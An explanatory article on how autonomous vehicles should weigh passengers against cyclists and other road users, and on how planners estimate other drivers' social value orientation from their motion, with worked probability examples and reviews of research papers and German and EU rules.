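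Participants generally didn't want to buy the casualty-minimising cars they approved of. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy different AVs, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that put its passengers first and 19 for one that minimised casualties. Making casualty-minimising cars compulsory was also unpopular. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

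These surveys asked about certain death, which is very different from the choices a planner usually makes. Someone who would never buy a car that might kill them to save ten strangers may not object to one that adds 1.6 in a billion to their risk when it passes a cyclist. The surveys also predate all robotaxi services. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, although they can choose another company or drive themselves.

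People seemed less selfish in another experiment, in which Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied 1,225 volunteers who made choices either as drivers or by programming an AV in advance. The volunteers programmed their cars to behave more cooperatively than they themselves drove, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019). The researchers attribute this to immediate rewards being less tempting to someone who is planning ahead.

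The stakes were much lower, though. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes volunteers deciding whether to run the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the environment. The effect didn't depend on their social values, and it also appeared in an abstract version of the task. This is decent evidence that people would program a car to let others merge, but weak evidence on whether they would accept a higher risk of injury to protect a stranger.

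### Who should get priority?

Passengers have a special claim on the car because they can't brake or steer it themselves. A company that carries them also has a legal duty to look after them. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, argued that nobody has a duty to give up their life for others just because they are using a car.

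The strongest argument for putting passengers first is that more people would use AVs. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's results suggest that many people would avoid a car that didn't favour them, and if AVs crash less than human drivers, wider use also benefits cyclists and pedestrians. Suppose AVs would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and impartial programming would prevent 10 more. If insisting on impartial programming delayed AVs by a year, it would take a century to make up for the lives lost.

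But the passenger chose the trip and benefits from it, while the cyclist bears whatever risk the car imposes. In the example, leaving 1 metre instead of 1.5 lowers the passenger's risk by 1.6 units and raises the cyclist's by 7. The adoption argument justifies this only if impartial driving would put many customers off, and surveys about certain death can't show how customers would react to risks this small.

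Giving everyone equal weight avoids such lopsided trades. A person who didn't know whether they would be the passenger, the cyclist or the oncoming driver would choose 1.5 metres, which gives them the lowest average risk. The German ethics commission similarly thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced everyone's risk equally, because it would then be in each person's interest before anyone knew who would get hurt. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination.

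But people often know which position they will be in. Someone who cycles to work and never takes a robotaxi always bears the cyclist's share of the risk. Choosing 1.5 metres over 1 also fails the commission's condition, because it lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the other two people's. And a planner that minimises only the total risk could impose a large risk on one person to spare many others a small one, which is why Geisslinger and colleagues added their other principles.

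The case for giving cyclists and pedestrians extra protection is that they gain nothing from the AV's trip, have no car body to protect them and pose little danger to anyone else. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) notes that they suffer a disproportionate share of severe injuries and deaths. Geisslinger and colleagues accept a version of this argument and assign motorised road users a small share of responsibility simply for the danger their mass creates.

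The 2025 paper also describes an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces their risks in order of priority. If the cyclist came first and the AV had to pass, it would leave the cyclist 2 metres of room. The oncoming driver, who gains nothing from the AV's trip either, would then face three times the risk they would at 1.5 metres. A planner with a strict ranking would do this even if the extra room made the cyclist only slightly safer.

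A moderate extra weight for the cyclist is easier to defend. If the cyclist counted two or three times as much as everyone else, the AV would still leave 1.5 metres here. The AV can also protect the cyclist by slowing down or waiting, which delays its passenger but doesn't shift the risk onto the oncoming driver.

### What public rules say

The German ethics commission put human life above animals and property, and prohibited any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, and said that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. A self-driving car therefore may not swerve into a bystander to save its passengers. The commission couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only choose how many to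 save. For everyday driving, it wanted self-driving cars to be defensive and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

Germany wrote part of this into law in 2021. According to the US Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires an AV to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority and, if it can't avoid endangering someone's life, must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) includes the government's notes on the bill, which give the same examples of these characteristics as the ethics commission did.

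Being a passenger probably isn't a personal characteristic in this sense, and the accident-avoidance rule doesn't rank passengers against people outside the car. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

Another part of the bill does favour people outside the vehicle. An AV must put itself into a "minimal-risk state" when, for example, it reaches the limits of what its system can handle. Section 1d defines this as the state that gives the greatest possible safety to other road users and third parties, and doesn't mention the passengers.

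How much room an AV should leave a cyclist falls under the general duties to obey traffic law and to avoid and reduce harm. The parts of section 1e about unavoidable harm don't apply, because the AV can usually pass without hurting anyone. A minimum passing distance in traffic law could rule out the 1-metre pass, but it wouldn't settle how much more room to leave.

In non-binding recommendations, the European Commission's expert group (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues) says that AVs shouldn't put any category of road user at more risk than conventional driving does. Every new model or software update has to meet this standard, and cleaner air or less congestion can't make up for additional injuries. If cyclists suffer more harm than expected for their time on the road, regulators may require AVs to give them more space, even if this disadvantages less vulnerable road users, provided that the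 total harm to them doesn't rise.

Suppose human drivers now leave cyclists 1 metre. An AV that leaves 1.5 metres cuts the total risk by about a third, but raises the combined risk of the two people in cars from 0.8 to 4 per billion passes. This manoeuvre alone would break the expert group's condition, but the group compares the total harm to each category of road user across all manoeuvres. If the AV's better driving elsewhere spares people in cars at least 3.2 units of harm for every billion cyclists it passes, it can leave the extra half-metre and still meet the condition. So how much room an AV may give cyclists under this rule depends partly on how much safer it is than a human driver in the rest of its driving.

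## How does a car estimate how selfish another driver is?

An AV's designers can choose how much weight it gives to other people, but the car has to estimate how much weight other drivers give to it. When changing lanes, for example, the AV can move into a gap if the driver behind the gap is likely to brake. Otherwise, it has to wait or try another gap. Drivers can't tell the AV their social value orientation (SVO), so the planner infers it from how they drive.

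Most methods use the same loop:

1. Assume that the driver tries to maximise a weighted reward, which combines their own outcome with the AV's according to an SVO angle.
2. Work out how a driver with each candidate angle would move.
3. Compare these predictions with how the driver actually moves.
4. Raise the probability of the angles that predicted the motion well, and lower the others.
5. Use the new probabilities to predict the driver's next few seconds, plan the AV's own motion, and start again.

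Every later step depends on the assumption in step 1. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* notes that game-theoretic models of merging treat people as rational and utility-maximising. Estimators usually relax this by assuming that drivers are more likely, but not certain, to choose the option they value more.

### A worked example

At the merge, braking costs the driver behind 2 units and gives the AV 4, while holding speed leaves both at zero. Suppose the planner considers only two candidates, an egoistic driver at 0° and a prosocial one at 45°, and starts by treating them as equally likely. A common rule makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(U), where U is the driver's weighted total. Holding speed has a U of zero, so

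probability of braking = exp(U) / (exp(U) + 1)

where U is now the total for braking. For the egoistic driver U is −2, and the probability is 0.12. For the prosocial driver U is 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 4 = 1.41, and the probability is 0.80.

If the driver brakes, Bayes' rule gives

probability of 45° = (0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.12) = 0.87

The table also shows what the planner should then expect from the driver in another situation like this one.

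| What the driver has done | Probability of 45° | Chance of braking next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Held speed once | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Braked once | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Braked twice, independently | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The last column can't exceed 0.80, because even a driver who is certainly prosocial holds speed one time in five. If merging gains 4 units and a crash loses 50, an AV that couldn't back out would need the driver to brake more than 93% of the time. The AV therefore needs a way to abandon the merge even when it is sure of the driver's type.

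The two instances of braking have to be separate decisions. If a planner counted ten frames of a single instance as ten decisions, it would put the odds that the driver is prosocial at about 200 million to one.

The result also depends on the scale of the payoffs, because in this rule the scale determines how consistently people choose. If every payoff were twice as large, one braking would raise the probability to 0.98 instead of 0.87. If every payoff were half as large, it would raise it to 0.71. The starting probabilities matter less here. Schwarting and colleagues cite research in which about 50% of people are prosocial and 40% individualistic, and starting from those proportions would give 0.89.

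### Solving a game for each angle

Real drivers choose from a continuous range of motions, and the planner has no direct measure of what each motion is worth to them. Schwarting and colleagues, in a 2019 paper that later estimators build on, learned these values from data through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. They modeled a driver's reward as a weighted sum of features such as progress, comfort and the distance between cars. The method looks for the weights that make recorded human driving most probable, under the same exponential rule as in the worked example. The recordings came from NGSIM, a US government dataset of traffic on Highway 101 in California.

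Predicting what a driver at 45° would do is harder than in the example, because the driver's best motion and the merging car's depend on each other. Schwarting and colleagues therefore solve for a Nash equilibrium. They combine the mathematical conditions for everyone's best response, along with the safety constraints, into one optimisation problem, because computing each driver's best response in turn until nobody changes their plan can take too long for a moving car. The solution contains the AV's own plan and its predictions for everyone else.

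The planner then scores each candidate angle against the driver's actual motion, using one of two likelihood functions given in the paper. One uses the distance between the predicted and actual paths. Suppose a driver ends up 0.5 metres from where a prosocial driver would be and 1.5 metres from where an egoistic one would be. Using a bell curve with an illustrative standard deviation of 1 metre, the probability that the driver is prosocial rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

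The other likelihood function measures how much worse the driver's motion was than the best one available to someone with that angle. A difference of one metre therefore matters a lot if it brought two cars close together, but little on an open road. The worked example uses a simple version of this approach.

To test the method, Schwarting and colleagues predicted the paths of human drivers in 92 merges from NGSIM, the dataset that had also supplied the rewards. In the baseline, each driver plans alone and treats the other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

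| How the model predicts drivers | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Each driver plans alone | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle updated online | 0.753 |

Treating the merge as a game improved the predictions a little, and adding an SVO angle improved them more. The paper reports an overall 25% reduction in squared error, which means the typical error in metres fell by about 13%.

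The fixed angle could differ from one merge to the next, so a car on the road couldn't have known it in advance. The updated angle still did better, because it could change during a merge. But the comparison doesn't include a single moderate angle for all drivers, such as 45°, so some of the improvement may come from assuming that people are generally considerate rather than from telling considerate drivers apart from selfish ones.

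In one of the recorded merges, both drivers looked egoistic after two seconds, and the driver in the through lane left too little room for the other to merge. By five seconds, that driver had dropped back, and their estimated angle had moved towards prosocial. After the other car merged, the through-lane driver closed the gap and looked egoistic again.

Across the dataset, merging drivers were estimated to be more competitive than the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.002). They may have driven this way more because their lanes were about to end than because of their personalities. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that an AV could become more competitive while merging, since other drivers expect it. They also say that a prosocial setting may be desirable for a cooperative AV.

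In a simulated left turn across traffic, the self-driving car waited for two selfish drivers to pass, then turned in front of an altruistic driver who had slowed down. A planner that couldn't tell the drivers apart might have waited for the road to clear, which may never happen in heavy traffic.

A patent on the method by Schwarting and colleagues, granted in January 2024, also describes a server that could compute the scores centrally and share them with other AVs nearby, so a car might have an estimate for a driver it had never encountered. That would help only if a driver's score stayed much the same from one encounter to the next.

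### Estimating a driver's goals as well

A driver may leave a gap for reasons unrelated to the self-driving car, such as wanting more distance from the car ahead. If a planner models all drivers as having the same goals, it will attribute such differences in driving to how much they care about others.

*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates a driver's goals and cooperativeness together. Its model gives each driver a personal reward based on distance to the car ahead, travel time, and the effort of changing speed or lane. The planner considers seven ways of weighting these three parts and four types of social value orientation (SVO). An altruistic driver gives no weight to their own reward, so all seven weightings count as one for that type, which leaves 22 combinations instead of 28.

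All 22 start out equally likely, and the planner updates their probabilities as in the worked example. A driver can't know what another driver wants most, so the model assumes that anyone who considers another driver's outcome gives equal weight to the three parts of that outcome.

In one simulation, all four cars near the AV were egoistic, but one of them wanted more room ahead and moved to the inner lane. Within a second, the planner estimated that this driver's goals probably involved travel time and distance to the car ahead. The AV sped up past another car and merged into the space.

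Li and colleagues ran the same simulation with an older controller that only estimates whether each driver is a leader or a follower. The lane change left that estimate at 50% for each role, so the AV slowed down and merged later, behind a car that the AV with the new planner had passed. The new planner had an advantage because the simulated drivers followed the same behaviour model that it used to interpret them.

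This first version also didn't predict how other drivers would react to the AV's next move. It estimated how cooperative they were, but couldn't work out which move would make them cooperate.

A fuller study, *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), tested the estimates on 6,774 vehicle paths from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The average position error stayed below 4 metres for predictions up to nine seconds ahead. Watching a driver for longer reduced the largest errors. The study didn't compare the method with a version that left out SVO, so the results don't show how much the SVO types contributed.

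In both studies, the planner also replaced 75 human drivers who had merged in the HighD recordings, and it merged successfully every time. In the fuller study, 64 of the merges took less than five seconds. But the recorded cars couldn't respond to the AV, and they had already responded to the human driver it replaced. In one case, a driver had changed lanes to let the human driver in, and the AV used that space.

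Li and colleagues also simulated 200 merges in which the other cars could react, using four different probabilities that a car would yield. The AV merged faster on average when more cars were willing to yield, but it succeeded every time, even when none were. Its perfect success rate therefore can't be evidence that the planner judged cooperativeness well.

The planner in this study uses its estimates only for the AV's benefit. It scores each path on the AV's own progress, and a collision only reduces that score to zero. It rules out a path only if the predicted chance of hitting another vehicle is above 50% at some step. In principle, a path with a 40% chance of a crash could score higher than waiting if it got the AV far enough ahead. Li and colleagues say in their first paper that designers could add other drivers' travel time to the score.

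### Predicting paths with SocialTraj

More recent work combines SVO estimates with neural networks that generate predicted paths. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) starts with three seconds of a driver's motion. An attention mechanism learns how relevant each moment is, so a sudden slowdown can count for more than steady cruising. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning then turns this weighted history into a probability distribution over SVO angles.

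A diffusion model predicts the driver's path over the next five seconds. It starts with random points and gradually turns them into a plausible path, using the driver's past motion, the estimated angle and the AV's planned path. The method draws several angles from the distribution and generates a path for each, so the predictions spread out when the angle is uncertain.

On NGSIM, the average error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the best of six other methods. On HighD, it was 0.24 metres, compared with 0.31. These averages are minADE scores, which are normally based on only the closest of several predicted paths. By a stricter measure, the error at five seconds on NGSIM was 2.85 metres, compared with 3.33 for the best competing method.

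Zhou and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the 2019 paper, by giving every driver the same angle.

| Angle used for prediction | Average error on NGSIM | Average error on HighD |
|---|---|---|
| No angle, and no AV plan | 0.41 m | 0.37 m |
| 0° for everyone | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| 45° for everyone | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| 90° for everyone | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Updated online | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

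Assuming everyone is prosocial was enough to beat all six competing methods on both datasets. Updating the angle for each driver then improved the predictions by only 3 or 4 centimetres on average, which is a real gain but much smaller than the gap between the first and last rows.

The AV's plan mattered at least as much as the updated angle. Without the plan, the error on HighD rose to 0.29 metres. In recorded traffic, the "plan" is presumably what the driver standing in for the AV went on to do, which partly reveals how the encounter ended. A real AV also has a plan, but may have to change it if the other driver doesn't cooperate.

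The estimated angles can be strange. In one NGSIM merge, a car travelling at about 16 m/s moved into a lane where another was doing about 7 m/s. The slower driver's estimated angle rose from near 0° to about 135° as that driver made room, then fell to about 22° after the merge. Zhou and colleagues interpret 135° as strong altruism, but in the formula it gives the driver's own outcome a negative weight, as if the driver wanted to be worse off. The merging driver's angle also rose towards 135° while that driver was speeding up again. Such an angle may still help predict a car's path, even if it describes the driver poorly.

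### When a driver's behaviour is informative

The planner can learn about a driver's SVO only when selfish and considerate drivers would behave differently. If the AV in the worked example were too far back to benefit from the braking, both kinds of driver would hold speed. If it were already moving across, so that both cars would lose 50 units if the driver held speed, both kinds would brake.

| Position of the AV | Egoistic driver brakes | Prosocial driver brakes | Probability of 45° after braking |
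|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting beside the gap | 12% | 80% | 0.87 |
| Too far back to benefit | 12% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Already moving across | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.50 |

When the AV is far back, selfish and prosocial drivers both usually hold their speed, so seeing a driver do this only lowers the probability that the driver is prosocial from 0.50 to 0.48. Seeing the driver brake raises it to 0.62, but this is a quirk of the formula. At 45°, the angle for a prosocial driver, the driver's own outcome has a weight of 0.71 instead of 1, so the model treats prosocial drivers as minding braking less, even when it helps nobody.

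When the AV is already moving across, the two cars affect each other strongly, but selfish and prosocial drivers alike brake to avoid a crash. If the planner treated this braking as a favour and used the numbers in the first row, it would estimate an 87% probability that the driver was prosocial.

Schwarting and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°. While the cars were far apart, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It quickly settled on the right value as the AV neared the end of its lane and the cars began to affect each other. After the merge, the estimate became less accurate and more uncertain again.

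*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates driving style from how drivers in the main lane immediately react to the AV. By contrast, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), which covers encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, calculates the SVO angle partly from how a road user's speed differs from the human average. This gives the planner an estimate at every moment, but someone may be walking slowly for reasons unrelated to the car.

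If an AV waits for a natural interaction, it also gets the best information late, when the lane is about to end. It can get that information sooner by probing, or moving in a way that should make the other driver react. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the AV couldn't confidently predict whether an altruistic driver would yield, so it slowed down and started to merge behind them. The driver responded by slowing down too, and the AV then accelerated and merged in front instead.

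*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) builds probing into the planner and tests it in 500 simulated lane merges and 500 crossings at an intersection without signals. The simulated humans reacted predictably to each probe, so probing them was easier than probing real drivers, who may not notice the AV or understand what it is doing.

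Overestimating another driver's cooperation can be dangerous. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* simulates an on-ramp merge in which the AV has to work out whether an approaching car will yield. A planner that overestimated cooperation crashed in two of 20 runs. The paper's own planner, which held back when it inferred that the other car wouldn't yield, had no crashes. It also merged faster, averaging 8.3 seconds compared with 11.5.

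## Do these estimates measure anything real about drivers?

The angle that a planner estimates on the road shares its name with a personality measure. *Predicting people's driving personalities*, MIT CSAIL's own account of the work by Schwarting and colleagues, describes it as classifying drivers' "social personalities". If the angle does measure personality, an AV could use one observation of a driver to help predict how that driver will treat other people later. If it only summarises a few seconds of motion, it may still help predict the next few, but the AV should then discard it.

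### How stable is SVO in psychology?

People's scores on the slider measure are fairly stable. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) tested 495 people in the Netherlands once a month for six months. The correlation between any two months was at least 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. About 71% of scores changed by less than 3° from one month to the next. The researchers excluded roughly 14% of responses as inconsistent, which probably makes the scores look a little steadier than they are.

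No money depended on the answers in that study. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) paid American online workers partly according to their choices and followed them for four years. Slider scores correlated with people's original ranking at 0.79 after a week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. They were more stable than choices in one-off economic games, but less stable than broad traits such as extraversion.

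People were most consistent about whether to consider the other person at all, and less consistent about how much. On the question that runs from a prosocial choice to an altruistic one, the correlation after four years was only 0.24. This is a problem for planners, which need an estimate of how much a driver cares about others to predict whether the driver will brake.

Scores also depend on the questionnaire. The main alternative to the slider measure, the triple dominance measure, has nine questions with three options each. For example, one question offers 480 points for both people, 540 for you and 280 for the other, or 480 for you and 80 for the other. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, report that in earlier studies the two measures put only about 70% of people in the same category. Because results on each measure vary from one session to the next,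 the highest agreement anyone could expect is about 80%.

In data from 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions, the slider measure classified fewer people as competitive, which accounted for about a third of the mismatch. Many of its questions have no competitive option, so competitive people often give the same answers as individualistic ones. Driving has the same limitation, because a driver can be generous only when somebody needs a favour.

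SVO predicts behaviour in the laboratory. The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites a meta-analysis in which 81 of 82 papers found that prosocial people cooperated more than "pro-self" (individualistic and competitive) people. But pro-self people cooperate about as much as prosocial people when they have a financial incentive to. Pletzer (2018) found in another meta-analysis that they are also more likely to cooperate when they expect their partner to do the same. So even in a simple game, cooperation reflects incentives and expectations as well as concern for the other person.

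### Do prosocial people drive differently?

Planners that use SVO assume that it affects who gives way. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, knew of no study that had tested this. They linked a driving simulator to a virtual-reality room for pedestrians and ran 32 pairs of people through repeated encounters at crossings, with the car 3 to 7 seconds away when the pedestrian stepped up to the kerb. Participants also completed the slider measure. At unmarked crossings, movement cues such as the car's distance affected who went first more than SVO did.

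SVO may still have an effect, because a study with 32 drivers can detect only fairly strong links between personality and driving. Giving way to a pedestrian, whom the drivers saw as a set of pink spheres, may also differ from letting a car merge.

A larger study, *Social values behind the wheel* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 947 drivers in Athens, Valencia and the West Midlands of England. The drivers completed the slider measure and rated how likely they would be to speed on roads shown in pictures. In the West Midlands, habitual speeders were more likely to say they would speed, but this link was weaker among more prosocial drivers. In Athens, the link was stronger among more prosocial drivers. In Valencia, where the sample was much smaller, SVO made no clear difference to the link.

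Courteous drivers weren't necessarily cautious either. In the West Midlands and Athens, drivers who said they help others overtake and let pedestrians cross were more likely to say they would speed, other things being equal. An AV might classify one of these drivers as selfish for speeding and wrongly predict that they wouldn't let it in.

All of this evidence comes from drivers' own reports. No published study appears to have compared drivers' slider scores with the SVO angles that a planner estimates from their driving. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) also points out that researchers lack a measure of drivers' social preferences that works across situations. Without one, they can't easily check whether a driver who looks prosocial when merging also looks prosocial when turning left.

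### A driver who changes within seconds

In the recorded merge that Schwarting and colleagues present as representative, the through-lane driver's estimated angle rose and fell within seconds. Slider scores usually move by only a few degrees in a month, so whatever changed during the merge was not a stable trait.

The driver's orientation may not have changed. Suppose a driver has a constant orientation of 35° and would lose 2 units of reward by braking for a merging car. While the merging car still has plenty of road, getting in might be worth only 2 units to its driver. Braking then requires an orientation above 45°, so the 35° driver doesn't brake. Near the end of the lane, getting in is worth 4 units, the threshold falls to about 27°, and the same driver brakes. A planner that used 4 units throughout would wrongly infer that the driver had become more generous. The rewards that Schwarting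 and colleagues learned from recordings change with the cars' positions, which should reduce this error, but those rewards may not match what a particular driver cares about.

The driver may also have been using a tactic. An egoistic driver could sensibly hold speed while the other car might still give up, then drop back once it clearly won't.

Some of the change is probably a fitting error. In the simulated merge, the estimate drifted once the cars stopped affecting each other, and the real driver's return to egoism could have the same cause.

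The method also assumes that drivers' choices form a Nash equilibrium. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, 2023) concluded that the choices of drivers and pedestrians did not form one. If merging drivers also depart from the equilibrium, part of that departure will show up in the estimated angle. The 135° that SocialTraj assigned to one driver looks like an error of this kind.

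Researchers can't tell a driver's tactics from fitting errors using one recorded merge. They would need many merges by the same driver, but the NGSIM recordings follow each car along only a short stretch of highway.

### Generosity or fear of a crash?

In the earlier example with two candidate drivers, one at 0° and one at 45°, a driver who held speed lost nothing. Suppose instead that the driver fears the AV will come across anyway, so that not braking costs them 3 units. For an egoistic driver, braking (−2) is now better than not braking (−3), and

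probability of braking = exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−3)) = 0.73

The prosocial driver's probability rises too, from 0.80 to 0.97. If the planner starts with 0.50 for each type and sees the driver brake, it gets

probability of 45° = 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.73) = 0.57

Without the fear, it was 0.87. The table shows how the evidence changes as the fear grows.

| Cost of not braking | Egoistic driver brakes | Prosocial driver brakes | Probability of 45° after braking | Probability of 45° after holding speed |
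|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 27% | 89% | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 95% | 99% | 0.51 | 0.13 |

As a driver's fear of a crash increases, braking becomes less informative about whether the driver is egoistic. Holding speed remains informative, because a driver who fears a crash and still doesn't brake is probably egoistic. But the planner can't observe how afraid the driver is, so it can't determine which row applies.

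An AV couldn't tell an egoistic driver with a fear of 3 from a fearless driver at about 39.5° by watching more encounters of the same kind, because both brake equally often, 73% of the time. It would need to see them in a different situation. If getting in were worth 8 units to the AV instead of 4, the fearless driver would brake 97% of the time, while the frightened egoist would still brake 73% of the time.

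Even that works only if the driver knows how much the AV would gain, which *SocialDriveGen* argues is unrealistic. A fearless driver at 45° who thought the AV would gain only 1 unit from getting in would brake just 33% of the time, and the planner would tend to classify them as an egoist.

Li and colleagues estimate a driver's goals and SVO together, which addresses part of the problem. But estimating more unknowns requires more evidence, and a merge lasts only a few seconds.

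### What recordings can pin down

In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which parameters of a driver model are identifiable, meaning that the available data can determine their values. They used recordings of evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., three with traffic lights and one without.

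Their model treats each encounter as a game in which every driver minimises their own cost while anticipating the others. Each of the 819 vehicles has ten parameters:

- the driver's desired speed and a delay in perceiving other vehicles
- weights on keeping to the desired speed, accelerating gently and steering gently
- weights on reaching the right position, speed and heading at the end
- weights on keeping a gap to the car ahead and avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic

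None of these is a weight on anyone else's outcome. The researchers searched for the values that best reproduced each vehicle's recorded path, and the reproduced paths came within 1.00 metre of the recorded ones on average.

They then varied one parameter at a time through nine values for 120 of the vehicles. If changing a parameter in at least one direction barely worsened the match with the recorded path, the recording didn't identify that parameter for that vehicle. They tested the interaction parameters only on vehicles that had someone to interact with.

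| Parameter | Vehicles for which the recording didn't identify it |
|---|---|
| Weight on keeping to the desired speed | 0% |
| Weight on gentle acceleration | 6% |
| Weight on keeping a gap to the car ahead | 21% |
| Delay in perceiving others | 50% |
| Weight on avoiding conflicts | 71% |

The formula for the conflict cost explains the last row:

conflict cost = ½ × w × average of exp(−d² / 18)

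Here w is the weight, and d is the predicted distance between the two vehicles in metres. The average covers predictions 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds ahead, assuming both vehicles keep going as they are. In the recordings, the typical predicted distance was 9 to 13 metres. The exponential is about 0.01 at 9 metres and 0.0001 at 13, so the conflict cost hardly affected what drivers did. Raising w from 10 to 1,000 typically changed a vehicle's position error by 6 centimetres or less.

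The weight has a large effect once vehicles get close. Khakpour and colleagues created 93 tight conflicts to simulate by taking 12 recorded pairs and shifting one vehicle in time, so that both would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. Raising w from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of conflicts that ended in a collision from 43% to 12% and increased the median smallest gap from 0.4 to 2.1 metres. The vehicles also braked more gently, because they adjusted earlier. A much larger penalty for contact, together with high conflict and steering weights, eliminated the remaining collisions.

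Two models of a driver can therefore fit the same recording about equally well but predict different outcomes when an AV cuts in close. An AV that has only observed the driver keeping well clear of everyone can't tell which prediction is right.

Khakpour and colleagues recommend setting the unidentified weights to meet safety and comfort targets. That makes sense for a traffic simulator, which needs plausible drivers who don't crash, but it doesn't help an AV predict how the driver in the next lane will react, because those weights come from the designer's targets.

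For vehicles going straight, the median conflict weight was 199 at the intersection without lights and 68 at the others. This difference is poor evidence that drivers take more care where no signal protects them, because the recordings barely constrain the weight. The researchers' test also couldn't reveal parameters that compensate for each other, as fear and generosity do in the example above, because it changed only one parameter at a time.

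### Self-interested drivers who anticipate each other

Khakpour and colleagues also built a cooperative version of their model, in which all the vehicles in an encounter jointly minimise the sum of their costs. After calibration, this version matched the recordings almost as well as the original, with an average error of 1.05 metres compared with 1.00. The researchers got a more informative comparison by predicting the movements of vehicles they hadn't used for fitting, giving each one the average parameters of similar vehicles.

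| Test | Error if drivers pursue their own aims | Error if they minimise the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the route known, all 819 vehicles | 7.45 m | 7.77 m |
| Only the route known, 521 vehicles with another nearby | 7.62 m | 8.04 m |
| End point also known, 96 other vehicles | 4.33 m | 4.09 m |

When the models had only the routes, the version with self-interested drivers predicted about 4% better than the cooperative one. A third version, in which each driver reacts to others but assumes they won't react back, had an error of 7.78 metres, so anticipating others' reactions also mattered. When the models also had the end points, the cooperative version did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

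The self-interested drivers in this model still give way, because conflicts and contact add to their own costs.

This doesn't establish that real drivers are egoistic, though. The cooperative version weighs everyone's costs equally, which in a two-car encounter amounts to 45° for both drivers. Khakpour and colleagues didn't test anything between the egoistic and cooperative versions, and a moderate angle, such as 20°, might have beaten both.

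In SocialTraj's highway tests, assuming 45° for everyone predicted slightly better than assuming 0°. The setting may explain the difference, because 703 of the 819 vehicles in Washington were at intersections with traffic lights, where the signals often determine who goes first and drivers have fewer chances to give way.

### What an AV can safely infer

An AV can reasonably use an SVO angle to predict what a driver will do in the next few seconds. In the tests by Schwarting and colleagues, updating the angle during a merge improved the predictions, whatever the angle was measuring. But the evidence doesn't support treating the angle as a fact about the driver's character, keeping it for a later encounter or sharing it with other AVs.

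A planner can predict what a driver will do without determining why. Suppose it treats a fear of 0 and a fear of 3 as equally likely, for both prosocial drivers and egoists. After a driver brakes once, it should assign a 68% probability to the driver being prosocial, but an 81% probability to the driver braking again in the same situation. The second figure is higher because frightened egoists also brake.

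The planner should also lower the confidence of its estimate over time. If there is a 20% chance each second that whatever caused the driver's behavior has changed, an 87% probability that they are prosocial falls to 62% after five seconds without new evidence. The 20% is illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate. The planner can update the estimate again when the driver does something new.

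Mistaking fear for generosity can also make the AV less considerate. If its software treats ready braking as a sign that a driver doesn't mind letting it in, and favors merging in front of such drivers, it may keep taking gaps from the most nervous ones.

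## How do merging and intersection games decide who goes first?

Knowing how selfish another driver is doesn't always tell an AV whether to go or wait. Suppose an AV and a human driver reach the same gap at the same moment, and each has to choose before seeing what the other does. The table gives the AV's payoff first and the driver's second.

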